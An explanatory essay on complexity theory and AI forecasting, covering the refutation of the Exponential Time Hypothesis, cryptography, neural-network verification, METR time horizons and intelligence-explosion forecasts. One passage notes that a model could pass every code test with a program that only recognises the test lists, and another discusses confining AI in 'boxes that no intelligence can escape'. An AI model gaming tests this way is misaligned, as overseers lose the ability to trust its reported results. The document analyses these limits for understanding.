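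Review of the two proofs has only begun. Anthropic's proof has about 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, and according to NDTV, the company wrote that no human mathematician had checked it. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that OpenAI published its proof about six hours later and that the two approaches differ. This difference makes a shared mistake less likely, but for now the result has the same status as the refutation of ETH.

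### How the odds of P = NP have changed

In Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), the complexity theorist Michael Sipser said of the search for a proof of P ≠ NP, "There's no road map". Aaronson reacted to the November results by suggesting that such a proof might not be far away, which is a large change of mood, though he already thought that P ≠ NP was very likely. Varun Kanade of Oxford told РБК-Україна that the results may bring researchers closer to resolving the question but that researchers will probably need new approaches. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented.

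Many theorists had concluded from 27 years of failure that 3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm. If the October proofs are correct, that conclusion was wrong, and someone inclined towards P = NP can argue that the long failure to find a polynomial algorithm is also somewhat weaker evidence against P = NP. Ryan Williams, who had put the chance of P = NP at 20% and had long doubted ETH, now has more reason to distrust arguments from failure.

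But the new algorithms achieve only a tiny part of the speedup needed for P = NP. If SH failed as well, Brunner and colleagues write, theorists could conjecture that satisfiability needs 2^(L^0.5) steps, or a number with some smaller fixed power of L in the exponent. If every such conjecture failed, they could conjecture running times such as 2^((log L)^3) or 2^((log L)^2). P = NP would require an exponent proportional to log L. At a length of a trillion, log L is about 40, L^0.5 is a million, and L/√(log L) is still about 160 billion.

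The refutation of ETH is therefore a reason to be slightly less confident that P ≠ NP, but the VP ≠ VNP result, if it holds up, is at least as good a reason to keep believing it. Gasarch's latest poll is from 2019, so nobody has measured how opinion in the field as a whole is divided now. None of the experts quoted by РБК-Україна took the autumn's results as evidence that P = NP.

### Cryptography

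Neither set of results breaks a cipher. Expressing the search for a 256-bit key as a 3-SAT problem produces formulas with far fewer variables than any of the crossover sizes, so the new algorithms offer no proven gain. Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't show that ciphers are secure either, because it would guarantee only that some instances of NP-complete problems are hard, and a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key.

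The widely used RSA system depends on the difficulty of factoring, which theorists don't believe is NP-complete. The yes-or-no version of factoring is to decide whether a number has a prime factor below a given limit. The complete list of prime factors is a short proof of the answer, whether yes or no, because a computer can quickly check that the factors are prime and multiply to the right number. If factoring were NP-complete, every "no" answer to 3-SAT would have a short proof too, and most theorists doubt that.

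A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would still break RSA, but a merely subexponential one is no threat. The best ordinary methods for factoring n-bit numbers already have an exponent that grows roughly like the cube root of n, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is far smaller than n/√(log n).

Aaronson has also mentioned unpublished cryptographic results. Without a paper or formal proof that others can examine, they remain unverified and can't support conclusions about cipher security or NP-complete problems.

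## What complexity theory implies for near-term general AI

AI systems improved a great deal at demanding intellectual work in 2025 and 2026, although nobody found a faster worst-case method for NP-complete problems that helps at any practical size. This suggests that a broadly capable AI does not need efficient solutions to those problems. If it did, AI systems should have stayed weak at such work while the problems stayed hard.

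The October algorithms are no exception, even if experts confirm them, because they overtake older methods only on formulas too large to write down. Confirmation seems likely. Two days after the announcements, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. He hadn't verified the original proof but thought it safe to assume that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false.

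### What AI systems achieved in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares them with people by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* recounts that the horizon at 80% success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. If "a few seconds" means ten, that is more than a thousandfold increase.

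The growth of the horizon also suggests that ordinary software work doesn't resemble worst-case search. If the computation needed for a task grew exponentially with its length, as it does for worst-case 3-SAT with the number of variables, each doubling of computing power would add only a fixed number of minutes to the horizon. Instead, the computing power used for training has grown about fivefold a year, and the horizon has doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That doubling rate amounts to eightfold growth a year. The comparison is rough, because better training methods contributed to the growth and hours of human work aren't the same thing as input length.

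The most striking result in research mathematics is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof a day later, using several independent checkers. Mathematicians do not yet fully understand the argument, and Alpöge wrote that he hadn't mastered all the mathematics around it.

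The proof has 17 million lines. If a line averages 40 characters and each character is one of 100 symbols, there are about 10^(1.36 billion) texts of that length, so exhaustive search was infeasible. In a letter that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how he steered the work towards a promising analogy before Claude took over most of it. The proof doesn't answer Gödel's question about a general method, because Alpöge and Claude proved only one statement.

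Zvi writes that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of very capable AI. He offers this in answer to the suspicion that AI companies report only the famous problems that suit their models. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. But outsiders don't know how many other problems the models failed to solve.

### What the record refutes

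These results refute the claim that large gains in programming and mathematics require efficient worst-case algorithms. They don't contradict any theorem, and a defender of the original argument can reply in two ways.

One limitation is that current AI systems aren't general. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the dispute over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president suggested that people may one day regard it as the first general AI. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it used software tailored to OpenAI's models, but 62.7% with the test's neutral software. The test's organisers say even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, because closed, predictable puzzles lack the complexity of the real world.

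Models also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that they reach 80% success on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers rather than specialists, who might be up to ten times as fast. But success on real tasks is also rising. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

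It is reasonable to say that current systems aren't general by a demanding definition, but their weaknesses don't support the argument from NP-hardness. Models have become very good at searching for proofs, which is a standard example of an NP-complete task. They do worse at choosing research directions and judging philosophical arguments, which nobody has shown to be NP-hard or even defined precisely enough to classify.

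The other reply is that the systems aren't human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues take this view and call the systems decoys. They may be right, but a system can prove theorems or displace programmers without thinking the way people do.

### Why checkable work improved first

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model partly to reinforcement learning and reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. Computers can check proofs and run programs against tests, so a trainer can score millions of attempts without paying experts. But it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction works, which gives the trainer only one score in that time.

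METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks of this harder-to-check kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments worse than people did.

The problems on which reinforcement learning works resemble problems in NP, in that a program can check their solutions quickly. The parallel is close for formal mathematics, where the time Lean takes to check a proof depends on the proof's length, not on how hard the proof was to find.

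The parallel is weaker for code, because tests usually cover only some inputs. A sorting program that passes 100 tests may fail on the next list, and a model could pass every test with a program that only recognises the test lists. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does what it should on all inputs. The theorem is one of more than 40 limits collected in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021). A trainer can avoid the problem by requiring a formal proof of correctness with each program, but then someone has to define exactly what "correct" means.

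A search can be hard even with a perfect checker. A computer can test a 256-bit key on a known message almost instantly. But with a good cipher, a key with 255 correct bits produces the same sort of gibberish as a key with none, so every failed attempt scores 0 and the learner can't tell when it is close. In mathematics, by contrast, a model can practise on easier theorems and reuse lemmas from failed attempts.

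Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, concludes from the Riemann proof that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. The cipher shows that this is too broad. It is also unclear how much of AI research one can easily test. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing code to run finished models. One can test such code for speed and accuracy, so testability can't fully explain where AI does well.

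### Tasks where hardness still applies to any system

Complexity theory limits systems that must guarantee an optimal or correct answer. A factory with ten jobs that each pass through ten machines can order them in about 4 × 10^65 ways, including orders that break the rules. Researchers published a famous problem of this size in 1963, and no one proved which schedule was best until the 1980s. Modern solvers handle it easily, but larger problems from 1993 still lacked a proven optimum three decades later.

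An AI might find the best schedule for such a factory by good judgement, but guaranteeing that it is the best requires a proof that no better schedule exists. Most theorists believe that some "no" answers to NP-complete problems have no short proofs. If they are right, even a superintelligent system would sometimes find no better schedule and still be unable to give a proof that anyone could check in a reasonable time.

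Complete verification of a neural network means proving that no permitted input leads to a forbidden output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues gave a proof that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for networks made of ReLUs. A ReLU is a common type of artificial neuron that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with only one layer of ReLUs.

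The six-clause formula in a, b, c and d from the beginning shows why. We can turn it into a network whose four inputs are numbers between 0 and 1:

- *Clauses:* Each clause scores the sum of its terms, with "not a" counted as 1 − a, up to a maximum of 1. One ReLU per clause can impose the maximum, because the score equals 1 − ReLU(1 − sum).
- *Inputs:* Each input scores its distance from 1/2, which takes two ReLUs to compute. The score is 1/2 if the input is exactly 0 or 1, and less otherwise.

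The network outputs the total, which is at most 8, with up to 6 from the clauses and 2 from the inputs. It reaches 8 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds, as happens when b and d are 1 and a and c are 0. A program that could always determine whether such a network's output stays below its upper limit would therefore solve 3-SAT.

Katz's team also wrote a verifier and applied it to networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so 2^300 combinations of "on" and "off", but the verifier could rule out most of these in large groups. Newer verifiers such as α,β-CROWN calculate limits on each neuron's output over a whole region of inputs. They consider "on" and "off" separately only where those limits are too loose, much as Concorde split its problem only when its lower bound stopped rising. This lets them verify much larger image classifiers, typically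 against small changes to a given image.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, so the theorem doesn't rule out guarantees for a particular system. Verifying a language model poses another problem, unrelated to NP-hardness, because nobody knows how to express "never deceives the user" as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs.

Exact long-range planning is harder still. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from one arrangement of on-off conditions to another, even when the planner sees everything and every action has a predictable outcome. Some plans are also too long to carry out. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves discs between three pegs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving 64 discs takes at least 2^64 − 1 moves, or about 585 years at a billion moves a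 second. No discovery about P and NP could reduce the number of moves. People and companies rarely need such plans, because they plan a few steps, see what happens and revise.

### Inferences that hold and inferences that fail

The following inferences from complexity theory to forecasts are sound:

- If P ≠ NP, no future AI will have a polynomial-time method that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. A company that advertises one is claiming to have settled P versus NP.
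- Larger data centres won't make guaranteed answers routine for worst-case inputs, because extra computing power adds so few variables to the formulas a program can handle.
- A safety plan that depends on proving that a large network behaves well on every input may fail because the proof takes too long, even with help from very capable AI.

These inferences fail:

- "The task is NP-hard or worse, so AI won't be much better at it than people." Chess and Go are counterexamples, even though theorists have proved the hardness of perfect play on large boards without assuming P ≠ NP.
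- "AI proves famous theorems, so NP-complete problems are becoming easy." Each theorem is a single instance.
- "ETH is false, so general AI is closer." The October algorithms speed up nothing that an AI system would run. It does matter that AI models discovered them, but a proof that ETH is true would have been just as impressive.
- "P ≠ NP, so AI can't become dangerous." Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, replies that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours.
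- "Ciphers rely on hard problems, so no AI can break them."

Adams proposes confining AI with obstacles built from hard problems, which he calls "boxes that no intelligence can escape". NP-hardness doesn't provide such boxes, since even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show that any cipher is secure. Attackers can also bypass a cipher, and Gwern writes that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

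Recent events also call for some caution about ciphers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency and two other government bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic said it had found a method quantum computers could use against encryption designed to resist them, though a review group cited in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* considers such threats largely hypothetical for now. Experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. Adams may therefore be right that good ciphers will survive, but they would survive because of their design rather than a theorem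 about NP.

### What forecasters argue from instead

The best-known forecasts from autumn 2026, both fast and slow, are based on measurements of AI progress. On the fast side, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who says some evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Both worry about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

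The most influential evidence for that loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, METR concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up.

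Forecasts of fast AI progress also extrapolate METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project has called them the best benchmark available for this purpose, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The extrapolation assumes that progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to messier work.

Naam's older case against an intelligence explosion started from complexity. In November 2026 he argues instead from the internal data of OpenAI and Google. He argues that between June and October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete reliably grew much more slowly than the fast forecasts had predicted. This argument is stronger than the old one because it concerns the work that would have to speed up for an intelligence explosion to happen, and because new data could prove it wrong.

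The writers who still use complexity arguments are mainly those who make claims about what AI can ever do. Van Rooij and Guest rely on the Ingenia theorem, which doesn't support their forecast. Adams gives no dates, but asks that anyone who wants extreme measures against AI first produce a theory as rigorous as computational complexity. That standard would also count against his own expectation that hard problems will probably limit AI, since no theorem shows that the things people fear from AI, such as hacking or deception, are hard in the cases that matter.

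The fast and slow forecasts differ mainly on whether AI caused the recent acceleration and whether skill at checkable tasks transfers to the rest of research. Companies hold most of the evidence on both points. Naam wants them to publish it, and Cotra, who is far more alarmed than he is, told Mother Jones much the same.
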